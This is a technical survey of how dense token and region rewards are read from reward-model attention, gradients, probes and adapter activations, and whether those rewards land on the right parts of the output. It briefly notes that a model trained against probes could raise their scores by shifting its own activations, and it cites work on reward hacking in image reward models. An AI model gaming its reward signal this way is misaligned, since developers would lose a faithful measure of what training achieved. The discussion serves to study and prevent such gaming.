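# Do Token and Region Rewards Taken from Model Activations Land on the Right Parts?

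## What it means for a reward to be attached to a token or region

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its outputs, scoring them, and changing its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it on large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and on image generators. Most of these systems give a single score to a whole output, such as an essay, a proof or a picture. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of the output to reinforce or discourage based on that score.

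Some methods use a dense reward, which gives many parts of the output their own number. The methods in this report take those numbers from the vectors a neural network computes, its attention weights, or its gradients. They assume that a number read at one position describes the content at that position. Whether that is true depends partly on what "the reward at position *i*" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

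### One score for a whole output

The score can come from a program that checks a final answer or runs a unit test. Where quality is a matter of judgment, it usually comes from a reward model. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which people compare pairs of outputs, developers train the reward model to predict those preferences as a single number, and they then train the language model to raise that number. The reward model typically scores the text only once it is complete.

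That one number may have to cover a lot of text. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Image generators have a similar difficulty. They start from noise and remove it over a series of steps. *TreeGRPO* (2025) models each step as an action, with a reward only for the finished picture.

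A single score for a whole output cannot separate its good parts from its bad ones. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that if a solution sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last line, training penalizes the good lines along with the bad one. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with two generated posters. The one with a malformed subtitle gets the higher overall score, so training reinforces the malformed letters and discourages the other poster's correct subtitle. Some rewards also depend on very few tokens, such as a check that a response has the right formatting tags. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that spreading such a reward evenly over the response leaves those tokens with only a small share of the credit.

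Still, the single score is noisy rather than wrong. A token that makes no difference appears in good and bad outputs alike, so over enough samples the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out. In the 2026 survey, Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. The noise is a bigger problem on long tasks, where Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) describe learning from a final score alone as unstable and inefficient in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*.

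### The update, token by token

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ for the output, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces it. The basic policy-gradient estimate, in the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for language models, is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

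Here $J$ is the expected score, $R$ the score of this output, and $b$ a baseline, roughly the score one would expect for the prompt. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the update is a sum over tokens too. Letting the factor in front vary with position gives the general form:

$$u=\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely given the text before it. The credit $c_t$ sets how far training moves in that direction, and a negative credit reverses it. When each output gets a single score, every $c_t$ equals $R-b$. Credit at position $t$ directly affects the choice of token there. Because all positions share the same parameters, it also affects other predictions as a side effect.

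A number $r_i$ read at position $i$ can enter this sum in two ways. A method may treat it as a reward that arrives at step $i$. The credit of a token is then usually the sum of all rewards from that token onward, $c_t=\sum_{k\ge t} r_k$, so $r_i$ also adds to the credit of every earlier token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does this with its rewards for reasoning steps. Alternatively, a method may use $r_i$ as a credit weight, a factor that multiplies only the update of token $i$.

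*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common baseline. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them, and gives output $g$ the advantage

$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the basic version every token of the output gets this same value as its credit. Suppose one answer in four is correct, with scores 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the correct answer gets +1.73 and each token of the wrong ones −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. (Practical versions also clip large changes and penalize drift away from a reference model.)

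*Flow-GRPO* (2025) carried the method over to image generators of the flow-matching kind. These normally turn noise into a picture deterministically, so the method adds randomness to give each step a probability. The next, slightly cleaner image is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density is a sum over the image's internal coordinates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, group those coordinates by patch, a small square of the image:

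$$\ell_{k,p}(\theta)=\sum_{d\in\Omega_p}\log \pi_\theta(x_{k-1,d}\mid x_k,c),$$

where $k$ counts the denoising steps, $\Omega_p$ is the set of coordinates in patch $p$, and $c$ is the prompt. A patch at a given step now plays the part that a token plays in text. Flow-GRPO itself gives all patches at all steps the same advantage. Yang and colleagues multiply it by a separate weight for each patch.

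### What methods read inside a network

The networks in question are mostly transformers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds one vector of numbers, an activation, for every token. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. Each position has a set of attention weights over the positions it can see, none of them negative and together summing to one, and these set how much of each other vector goes into its own. Leaving out the learned transformations, as Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, do for a theoretical argument, a layer computes

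$$h_i^{\ell+1}=h_i^{\ell}+\sum_j a_{ij}^{\ell}\,h_j^{\ell}.$$

The vector at position $i$ initially describes token $i$, and each layer adds information from other positions. After a few dozen layers, the vector may mostly describe other tokens. In a typical language model, the added information comes only from earlier positions, while in an image network it can usually come from any other patch.

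A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum $\theta_{\text{probe}}\cdot h_i+\beta$, that turns such a vector into an interpretable number. Researchers fit it to labeled examples, such as true and false statements. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats the standard caution that a probe can learn the task from its own training data, so high accuracy does not establish what the network itself represents.

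Vision transformers divide an image into squares and represent each square with a vector called a patch token. A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 14-by-14-pixel squares gives 256 patch tokens. Many of these networks also add a class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image.

### Reading position, source and decisive choice

Suppose a method computes $r_i=f(h_i)$ from the activation $h_i$ and uses it as the reward at position $i$. The reading position is where the method takes the activation from the network, which here is $i$. We can find it from the method's code, without an experiment.

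The source of $r_i$ is the part of the input that $r_i$ depends on, which may be a single token, a phrase or the whole image. One can find it by changing parts of the input while holding the rest fixed and checking which changes affect $r_i$.

The decisive choice is the token or region that, had the generator produced something else there, would have changed the result. Zhang's survey supplies a formal version. For text it amounts to

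$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,y_{<t},y_t\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,y_{<t},y'\big].$$

To test whether token $t$ was the decisive choice, one replaces it with an alternative $y'$ drawn from some distribution $q$, lets the generator finish the text, and compares average scores. The result depends on $q$ and on how the text continues, so a claim about credit is incomplete without them. Zhang warns against combining predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified quantity called "credit". The source of a reward concerns the scoring network, while the decisive choice concerns the generator and the result.

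A reward is localized when its reading position, source and decisive choice coincide. Nothing in the arithmetic of a transformer guarantees this.

### A false sentence

Suppose a user asks a model what the capital of Australia is and where it lies, and the model answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. It lies inland." The capital is Canberra, which does lie inland, while Sydney is on the coast. A checker gives 1 if the answer names the right city and both sentences are true, and 0 otherwise, so this answer scores 0.

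Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" raises the score to 1. Changing "inland" to "on the coast" makes the second sentence true of Sydney, but the score stays at 0. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, and that it always continues correctly after "Canberra". If the alternatives are drawn from the model's own distribution, $\Delta$ for "Sydney" is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If the alternative is always "Canberra", it is −1. Once the model has written "Sydney", no continuation scores 1 unless it retracts the answer, so $\Delta$ is zero for every later token, including "inland", even though "inland" is false of Sydney.

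A truth probe run over each token of "The capital of Australia is Sydney." may well give its strongest "false" reading at the full stop, since the sentence is complete only there. The reading position is then the full stop. The source certainly includes "Sydney", but it also includes "capital" and "Australia", since "The capital of New South Wales is Sydney" is true and should change the reading. If training uses the reading as a credit weight, it mainly makes a full stop less likely after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and hardly changes the choice of city. If training uses the reading as a reward at that step, "Sydney" gets the penalty, but so do "The", "capital" and "of".

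This could realistically happen at the full stop. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and asked whether the statement was true. They then took activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and swapped them in, one position and layer at a time. Swaps at the city's name moved the model's answer toward "true", and so did swaps at the last word and the full stop, several words after the only difference between the prompts. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the activations there store whether the statement is true, though they saw a more context-dependent pattern in the largest model of the family.

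*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that full stops and question marks in GPT-2's later layers carried all the information needed to answer a question, but in a Gemma model they were not both necessary and sufficient at any layer. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject the assumption that truth is encoded at the last token. They also show that a common type of probe confidently classifies words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false before the sentence has made a claim. A reward built on that probe would reward tokens that are neither true nor false.

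### A malformed hand

Suppose a generated portrait shows a person in front of a plain wall, with six fingers on one hand. A vision transformer scores the image, and a method reads one number from each of the 256 patch tokens to find where the picture is bad. The lowest number comes from a patch of blank wall, not from the hand.

The score is read at the wall, but it could still come from the hand. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reported that large vision transformers use some patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image, and discard local detail there. Ma and colleagues trace part of this to patches copying from the class token. In one widely used network, the affected background patches gave that token up to 40% of their attention at a middle layer. An experimenter could check the portrait by repairing the hand without changing the wall's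 pixels. The wall's score depends on the hand if it rises after the repair, but not if it changes only when someone repaints the wall.

The generator made the decisive choice in the hand's patches, and when it did so matters as well as where. Hu and colleagues note that the layout of text in a picture is not yet settled in the early, noisy steps, and the same is presumably true of a hand. A patch that ends up as part of a finger may not have been one when the number of fingers became fixed. If the credit weight is placed on the patches with the low number, training would discourage the wall and leave the fingers mostly unchanged.

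Gradients can also point to the wrong regions. Yang and colleagues found that a reward model's gradient is often largest in regions that have nothing to do with the prompt. The hand may also never have lowered the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used image reward models fail to penalize structural artifacts. If that happened here, changing where the reward is placed would not fix the fingers.

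### Which evidence bears on which question

No single kind of study covers reading position, source and decisive choice together with the effect on learning.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Given certain credits and certain true effects, does the update still raise the expected score? | Where do the numbers from real networks land? |
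| Measurements of image features and of language-model activations | What is the source of a number read at this position? | Would a different choice there have changed the result? |
| Randomization and masking tests of saliency maps (scores for how much each part of an input influenced an output) | Does the map depend on what the network learned, and does the network's output depend on the parts it marks? | Which of the generator's choices was decisive? |
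| Tests of attention weights | Does the output change when the weights change? | Is a heavily weighted token one the generator should have written differently? |
| Experiments that change tokens | Which choice was decisive, for given alternatives and continuations? | Does training on a reward that finds it work better? |
| Training runs with random, shuffled or uniform credit | Does the position of the credit affect what the model learns? | Why does it, or why not? |

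The training runs come closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it is easy to conclude too much from them. In a shuffled-credit control, the experimenter keeps each output's credit values but permutes their positions. If the shuffled run does as well as the original, the original positions may have been no better than chance, or position may hardly matter for that task. To tell which, the experimenter must separately measure which choices were decisive.

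## How rewards are read out of activations, attention and gradients

While computing its score, a reward model also calculates attention weights and an activation for every token, and a backward pass gives a gradient for each token. Developers can get all of these with little extra computation. Grading each part of an output separately would mean paying people, running a larger model, or generating many continuations from each point and comparing how they end. But each method that uses the reward model's internal signals instead has to make some version of the locality assumption.

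### Attention weights as shares of the score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of taking token rewards from a reward model's attention. Earlier work had used attention for credit assignment, but it had to train an extra model. The paper's method, Attention Based Credit, uses the reward model the developer already has.

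The reward model computes its score $r$ from the vector at the last token. Chan and colleagues therefore take the attention weights from that token to the rest of the text, in the last layer. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. The method averages over the $H$ heads, drops the prompt, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one over the $L$ generated tokens:

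$$\alpha_i=\frac{\bar a_{Li}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\bar a_{Lj}},\qquad \bar a_{Li}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(h)}_{Li}.$$

Token $i$ then receives the share $\alpha_i r$. A setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the score the method spreads out and how much stays at the end:

$$r_i=\beta\,\alpha_i\,r\quad(i<L),\qquad r_L=\beta\,\alpha_L\,r+(1-\beta)\,r.$$

The rewards always add up to $r$, so this is a redistributed reward. Chan and colleagues also prove that the redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

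For example, the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." might have a score of −1 with $\beta=1$, and its seven tokens, including the full stop, might have attention shares of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. "Sydney" then gets a reward of −0.20 and the full stop −0.40. But a token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, which is −0.60 for "Sydney", −0.95 for "capital" and −1 for "The", so the first word gets the largest penalty before any correction.

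The correction comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm that Chan and colleagues use. PPO trains a second network to predict the remaining reward at each position and compares the rewards that arrive with that prediction. Its usual estimator also gives less weight to rewards that arrive much later. A large share of the reward at one token therefore mostly affects that token and those shortly before it, to the extent that the second network did not predict it.

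The locality assumption is that the last layer's attention to position $i$ measures how much token $i$ mattered to the score. Chan and colleagues write that attention maps "can be seen as feature attribution", and they choose the last layer as the one most relevant to the prediction. But by the last layer, the vector at position $i$ also describes earlier tokens. Heavy attention to the full stop could mean that the reward model is using information about "Sydney" held in the full stop's vector.

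Chan and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem. Attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the total score. If a response has one excellent sentence and one terrible one, and the reward model attends to both, both get a reward or both get a penalty. They suggest that attribution methods that detect both positive and negative contributions could help, but these take more compute. The method also requires the reward model and the generator to split text into the same tokens, because otherwise the shares don't match the generator's tokens.

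One tested variant takes the attention weights from the generator itself. This changes the assumption considerably, because the generator's attention shows which earlier tokens it used while writing and is calculated without assessing whether the result was good.

### Gradients at the input

Gradients avoid one weakness of last-layer attention. Before the first layer, a network represents each token by an embedding, a vector that depends only on which token it is. The gradient of the score with respect to that embedding accounts for every path by which the token influences the score, including paths through other positions. The number at position $i$ therefore reflects how input token $i$ affects the score, at least for very small changes to its embedding.

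Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply this to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Their method is called P2T, for process-to-token. It defines the influence of a token as the change in the step's score when a "null" token takes its place:

$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}),$$

where $E$ is the sequence of embeddings up to the end of the step. Computing this exactly would take one pass through the reward model for each token. P2T instead estimates it with a first-order Taylor expansion,

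$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing),$$

which is the inner product of the gradient at the token with the difference between its embedding and the null token's. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens at once.

P2T then uses the size of the influence, without its sign, to add a bonus to the step's reward $R_s$:

$$r_i=R_s\,(1+\eta\,w_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j\in s}|I_j|}.$$

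The default value of $\eta$ is 0.5. Wu and colleagues add $r_i$ only to the GRPO advantage of token $i$. They call it a reward, but unlike a reward in Attention Based Credit, it does not count toward the credit of earlier tokens. It is also added to the token's credit, whereas a credit weight would multiply that credit.

Dropping the sign means that when the process reward model judges a step to be wrong, a token that *raised* the step's score gets a heavier penalty than a token with no influence. Wu and colleagues tried a signed version, but it did worse, averaging 52.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks against 53.8% for the unsigned one. They suggest that the positive and negative terms may not balance within a step.

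The results depend heavily on the choice of null token. The default is the reward model's padding token, which almost never occurs inside a response and gives the 53.8%. The average of all embeddings in the vocabulary gives 52.5%, a vector of zeros 51.4%, and the token that marks the end of a response 50.3%. Giving every token its step's reward with no bonus yields 50.6%, so a poor choice of null token can remove the whole benefit. Wu and colleagues think the end token fails because it signals to the reward model that the response is complete, which is closely tied to what that model scores. A token's influence always depends on what replaces it, just as $\Delta_t$ in the previous section depends on which alternatives are drawn.

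P2T makes three assumptions about locality. The first is that the tokens responsible for a step's score are in that step. If a solution copies a number incorrectly in step 2 and the reward model detects the error only in step 4, the tokens of step 4 share the penalty. The second is that a linear estimate remains accurate over the distance between two real words. The third is that influence on the reward model is a good guide to what the generator should have done. Replacing "Sydney" with padding tests how the score changes when the city is missing, but not what would have happened if the generator had written "Canberra" and continued from there.

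The reported gains are large compared with the size of the bonus. In a step of 100 tokens, the average token gets a bonus of 0.5% of the step's reward, and a token with a fifth of all the influence gets 10%. Yet adding these bonuses raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, from 50.6% to 53.8%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO alone. Doubling or halving $\eta$ changed the result by at most 0.6 points. A few influential tokens may matter enough to explain the gains, but distributing the bonuses unevenly in some other way might have worked equally well. None of the ablations tests this by giving the same bonuses to the wrong tokens.

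### Gradients of the answer

Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, do without a reward model. They train models on mathematics problems where a program checks the final answer, and use the gradient of the trained model's own prediction of that answer. Let $\mathcal F$ be the positions of the final answer, which the model writes inside a marked box. The answer loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ans}}=-\sum_{t\in\mathcal F}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

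and the saliency of token $t$ is

$$s_t=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t}\odot e_t\right\rVert_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A few tokens have saliencies thousands of times larger than the rest, so GRAIL takes logarithms, subtracts the mean over the response and divides by the standard deviation. With $z_t$ for the result, the credit weight is

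$$w_t=\operatorname{clip}\big(1+0.5\,z_t,\;0.5,\;5\big).$$

GRAIL multiplies each token's advantage by this weight. A token one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.5 times the usual update, and any token more than one standard deviation below the mean gets half.

The saliency $s_t$ measures how sensitive the answer is to a token's embedding. It has no sign, and it is not quite an estimate of the effect of removing the token. The first-order effect of replacing an embedding with zeros is the *sum* of the coordinates of that product. If two coordinates are 3 and −3, they cancel and the estimated effect is zero, but the saliency is $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$. The answer here is the one the model gave, even if it is wrong. In a wrong solution, a correctly copied number can be just as salient as the mistake that followed it, since the wrong answer depends on both.

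Pala and colleagues set some weights by hand. Tokens inside the answer get the maximum weight of 5, because their own saliency is often low. The marker that opens the answer box gets 1, since its closeness to the answer would otherwise inflate its weight. Everything after the answer also gets 1, because later tokens cannot affect the answer and have almost no saliency. A reasoning token would need a log-saliency eight standard deviations above the mean to reach the weight given to every answer token. Some of GRAIL's gain could therefore come from emphasizing the answer. Their two ablations vary the layer where GRAIL takes the gradient and the responses to which it applies the weights, so they do not test this possibility.

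In the layer ablation, accuracy fell as the gradient was taken at deeper layers. On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 58.15% with the gradient taken at the input embeddings, 56.01% at the first hidden layer, 55.05% at a middle layer and 53.41% at the second-to-last layer. Ordinary GRPO, which gives every token the same credit, reached 55.20%. So with the hand-set weights in place throughout, saliency from the deepest layer did worse than uniform credit. Pala and colleagues explain that a gradient taken late misses the influence that a token has already had on others through earlier layers. The vector at a deep layer also contains information from other tokens, so sensitivity to it is less specific to the token at that position.

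Even at the input, the weights depend on position as well as content. Averaged over many responses, they are highest in the first and last tenth of the reasoning. Pala and colleagues say that tokens there accumulate gradient "regardless of their semantic content". All later tokens can attend to the opening tokens, and the closing tokens come right before the answer. In the middle, weights are close to 1 in correct solutions and somewhat higher in wrong ones. Pala and colleagues hypothesize that the higher weights mark where the reasoning failed, but an average over positions can't confirm that, and they did not compare the weights with labeled errors.

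Across five models, GRAIL beat GRPO by 3.6 points on average. For the two Qwen3 models, the headline scores come from the best version, which applies the weights only to wrong solutions. Applying them to all solutions cuts the gain on Qwen3-8B from 4.3 points to 1.1. Applying them only to correct solutions left Qwen3-4B at 53.33%, below plain GRPO. Pala and colleagues conclude that GRAIL is better at finding errors than at finding the steps that made a solution succeed. They also compare GRAIL with OAR-G, an earlier method based on similar ideas about gradients, which estimates a token's influence by adding noise to the embeddings. OAR-G beat GRPO by about 2 points on Qwen3-4B and lost to it by about 2 on Qwen3-8B.

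GRAIL's locality assumption is that the choice of a token deserves a larger update if the answer is sensitive to that token. Pala and colleagues acknowledge that a first-order measure misses counterfactual contributions and tokens that matter only in combination. Missing counterfactual contributions is the more serious problem here, because the decisive choice is defined by a counterfactual.

### Probes that find claims and grade corrections

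*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses hidden states to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses four probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then labeled them for training by picking out the checkable claims and searching the web to decide whether each was supported. The first probe learned to find claims by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A second probe learned to use the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that it is false.

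When the second probe flags a claim, RLFR opens a separate context and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, read activations from this new text and estimate the probability that it properly resolves the false claim. The reward is a product:

$$\text{reward}=\text{legibility}\times\text{substantiveness}\times\text{probe score}.$$

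The original model judges the first two factors in words. During training, the reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. If the probes ran on the trained model's own activations, that model could learn to raise their output by changing its activations without changing its claims.

RLFR depends less on exactly where the information is than a truth probe run on single tokens does, because its second probe combines evidence from a whole claim. The information can be at the name, the last word or somewhere in between. RLFR still assumes that the activations within a claim show whether that claim, rather than another one, is false. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney. It lies inland.", activations over the second sentence could reflect the error in the first.

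The reward is one number for a whole retraction or correction. It is not redistributed across tokens or used to weight the credit each token gets. Training therefore rewards good replies to a flagged claim but never directly penalizes the false claim where the model wrote it, so any improvement in the original writing is a side effect.

This matters for interpreting the main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues obtained it with the probes still running and with the best of 32 sampled interventions for each flagged claim. It has three parts:

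- 10 points come from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points come from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points come from the interventions resolving the claims they address.

Only the first part measures what training did to the model's ordinary writing. Without inserted corrections, the total reduction was 31%, about the same as the untrained model achieved with the probes and inserted corrections. This smaller gain doesn't seem to come from caution, since the trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6).

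Prasad and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions of the trained and original models. The predictions diverged 10–20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, with a lot of variation between runs. So training changed the model's predictions on supported claims nearly as much as on unsupported ones.

On held-out data, the second probe separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In actual use, when it relied on the first probe to find the claims, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false ones. The model corrected 22% of the false claims the probe caught, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly.

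Prasad and colleagues inspected the reward probes' own attention weights in a few examples. For successful corrections, the weights fell mostly on names and relations. For a failed correction, more fell on punctuation. This is harmless when the probe returns one score for the whole text, but using the same weights to divide the reward among tokens would give credit to punctuation.

### The change made by an adapter

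A different use of hidden states comes from Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*. It applies to models that developers train with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original network and trains only a small set of added matrices, the adapter. ARCA runs each output through the network twice, with the adapter on and off, and measures how far the last-layer vector moves at each position:

$$s_t=\lVert h_t^{\text{adapted}}-h_t^{\text{base}}\rVert_2,\qquad w_t=\frac{s_t+\varepsilon}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}(s_k+\varepsilon)}.$$

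The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. ARCA multiplies each token's update by $w_t$, so these are credit weights.

Lafuente-Mercado's motivation is that other easily computed signals work badly with LoRA. Examples include weighting tokens by how improbable the model found them, or by how much their probability has changed since training began. LoRA's adapter can change the network only slightly, so these numbers mostly reflect the original model or tiny differences that normalization exaggerates. In his experiment, such signals concentrated the credit as heavily as if 5–7% of the tokens shared all of it equally, compared with 33% for ARCA.

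ARCA assumes that the adapter changes the vector most at the tokens where an update is most useful, so it gives more weight to tokens where training has already had an effect. The formula uses neither the score nor the final answer, so a correct and an incorrect solution with the same adapter changes get the same weights. The difference at position $t$ also includes changes that the adapter made at earlier tokens, which reach later positions through attention. And because a language model uses the last-layer vector at one token to predict the next, a large change there may concern the next token.

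The results give little reason to prefer ARCA to uniform credit, and they show that credit can be less concentrated without being better placed. On 200 held-out mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 62% when trained with uniform credit and 59% when trained with ARCA. With four attempts at each problem, the models solved 67.5% and 68%, a difference of one problem. Lafuente-Mercado ran one seed for each setting and presents the numbers as descriptive.

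### Patch scores and gradient maps for images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, take a reward for an image generator from the vision transformer DINOv2. They freeze DINOv2 and train a small classification head $h_\phi$ to tell high-quality reference images from the generator's own. The same head reads the class token $f_{\text{cls}}$ and a random set $S$ of $n$ patch tokens:

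$$R(x)=\lambda_g\,h_\phi(f_{\text{cls}})+\lambda_l\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}h_\phi(f_j),$$

with the two weights in a ratio of 7 to 3. The reward is adversarial because the head keeps training on new images as the generator improves, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed flaw in the score.

Mao and colleagues average the patch scores and add the result to the global score, so GRPO receives one number per image and gives every region the same advantage. The method does not redistribute a reward over the image or apply credit weights to it, although they describe their rewards as dense visual signals, in contrast to a single scalar.

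They expect the patch tokens to capture fine texture and detail, and the class token to capture meaning and overall structure. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* found that some patch tokens in DINOv2 itself hold information about the whole image. When the reward samples these tokens, its "local" part also reflects the whole image. Because of the averaging, this would only change which qualities the total score measures, and would not put credit on the wrong region.

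Using the individual scores $h_\phi(f_j)$ as rewards for their own patches would be much riskier. During training, the head learns to score every sampled patch of a generated image low and every sampled patch of a reference image high, so a good patch of wall in a generated portrait gets the same label as a malformed hand. The head therefore learns to detect whether a patch token looks like it came from a generated image, which may have little to do with whether the patch has a flaw. In human comparisons, evaluators preferred the trained generator's aesthetics to the original's 72.4% of the time, but no ablation removes the patch term to measure its effect.

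SGA-Flow-GRPO, also known as ReSC-Flow-GRPO, does give regions different credit. Yang and colleagues compute the gradient of a reward model's score with respect to the finished image $x_0$, in the generator's internal (latent) coordinates, and take its length at each location:

$$G_p=\lVert\nabla_{x_{0,p}}R(x_0,c)\rVert_2.$$

Gradient sizes vary widely between images and have extreme outliers. The method therefore subtracts the median over the image and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ then turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1:

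$$S_p=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{G_p-\operatorname{median}(G)}{\tau\,\operatorname{MAD}(G)}\right).$$

Finally, the method reduces the map to one credit weight per patch and multiplies the image's advantage by that weight at every denoising step.

The minus sign means that regions with large gradients get little credit. Yang and colleagues chose this because they had seen large gradients in irrelevant regions. GRAIL instead gives more credit where the gradient is large. Both report gains over uniform credit. The two settings differ in many ways, but it is hard to see how both results could confirm that the size of a gradient shows which parts deserve credit.

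In the portrait with six fingers, the minus sign helps if the large gradients are on the wall. But a gradient shows where a small change would raise the score, and a reward model that gave the image a low score because of the hand might well have its largest gradient there. The hand would then get almost no credit, and training would hardly discourage the extra finger.

The map is also less gradual than Yang and colleagues suggest. They reject hard object outlines because errors at the edges would cause trouble, and they recommend $\tau=0.1$ as a fairly smooth setting. At that value, a location one MAD above the median gets $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005, and a location one MAD below gets nearly 1. By definition, half of all locations are at least one MAD from the median, so at least half the map is practically zero or one before the reduction to patches.

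The map and the reward also come from different sources. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues use the score on GenEval as the reward. GenEval is a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the requested objects, numbers, colors and positions. That check has no gradient, so they use gradients from two reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, to distribute credit for the GenEval score. The method therefore assumes that the regions those models are sensitive to are also the ones that should get credit for the GenEval score. It also assumes that a region of the finished image corresponds to the same region at every earlier, noisier step.

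SGA-Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. Most of the speedup came from a change to GRPO's limit on updates, which applies when the new probability of an output moves too far from the old one. Yang and colleagues apply this limit to each patch separately instead of to the whole image. Adding the gradient map improved the test score but hardly changed the training speed.

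### The assumptions side by side

The papers support these assumptions mostly with benchmark scores after training. That is indirect evidence, since a score can improve for reasons other than well-placed credit.

| Method | Signal | Reading position | Use in training | Locality assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit, Chan and colleagues | Attention from the last token in the reward model's last layer | Each generated token, after mixing in earlier layers | Redistributed reward | A heavily attended position holds a token that mattered to the score |
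| P2T, Wu and colleagues | Estimated change in a step's score if padding replaced the token | Input embedding of each token in the step | Addition to the token's own advantage | The tokens that most influence a step's score are the ones to reinforce or discourage |
| GRAIL, Pala and colleagues | Sensitivity of the model's final answer | Input embedding of each token | Credit weight | Tokens to which the answer is sensitive deserve larger updates |
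| RLFR, Prasad and colleagues | Probes on hidden states | Claims in the answer, then the text of a retraction or correction | One reward per retraction or correction | Activations within a claim show whether that claim is false |
| ARCA, Lafuente-Mercado | Change in the hidden state due to the adapter | Last-layer vector at each token | Credit weight | Updates are most useful where the adapter already changes the network most |
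| Adversarial DINOv2 reward, Mao and colleagues | Classifier trained to recognize generated images | Class token and sampled patch tokens | One reward per image | Patch tokens describe local detail |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO, Yang and colleagues | Size of the reward gradient, inverted | Each location of the finished image | Credit weight | Regions with small gradients are the ones relevant to the prompt |

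## What theory says about rewards placed on the wrong part

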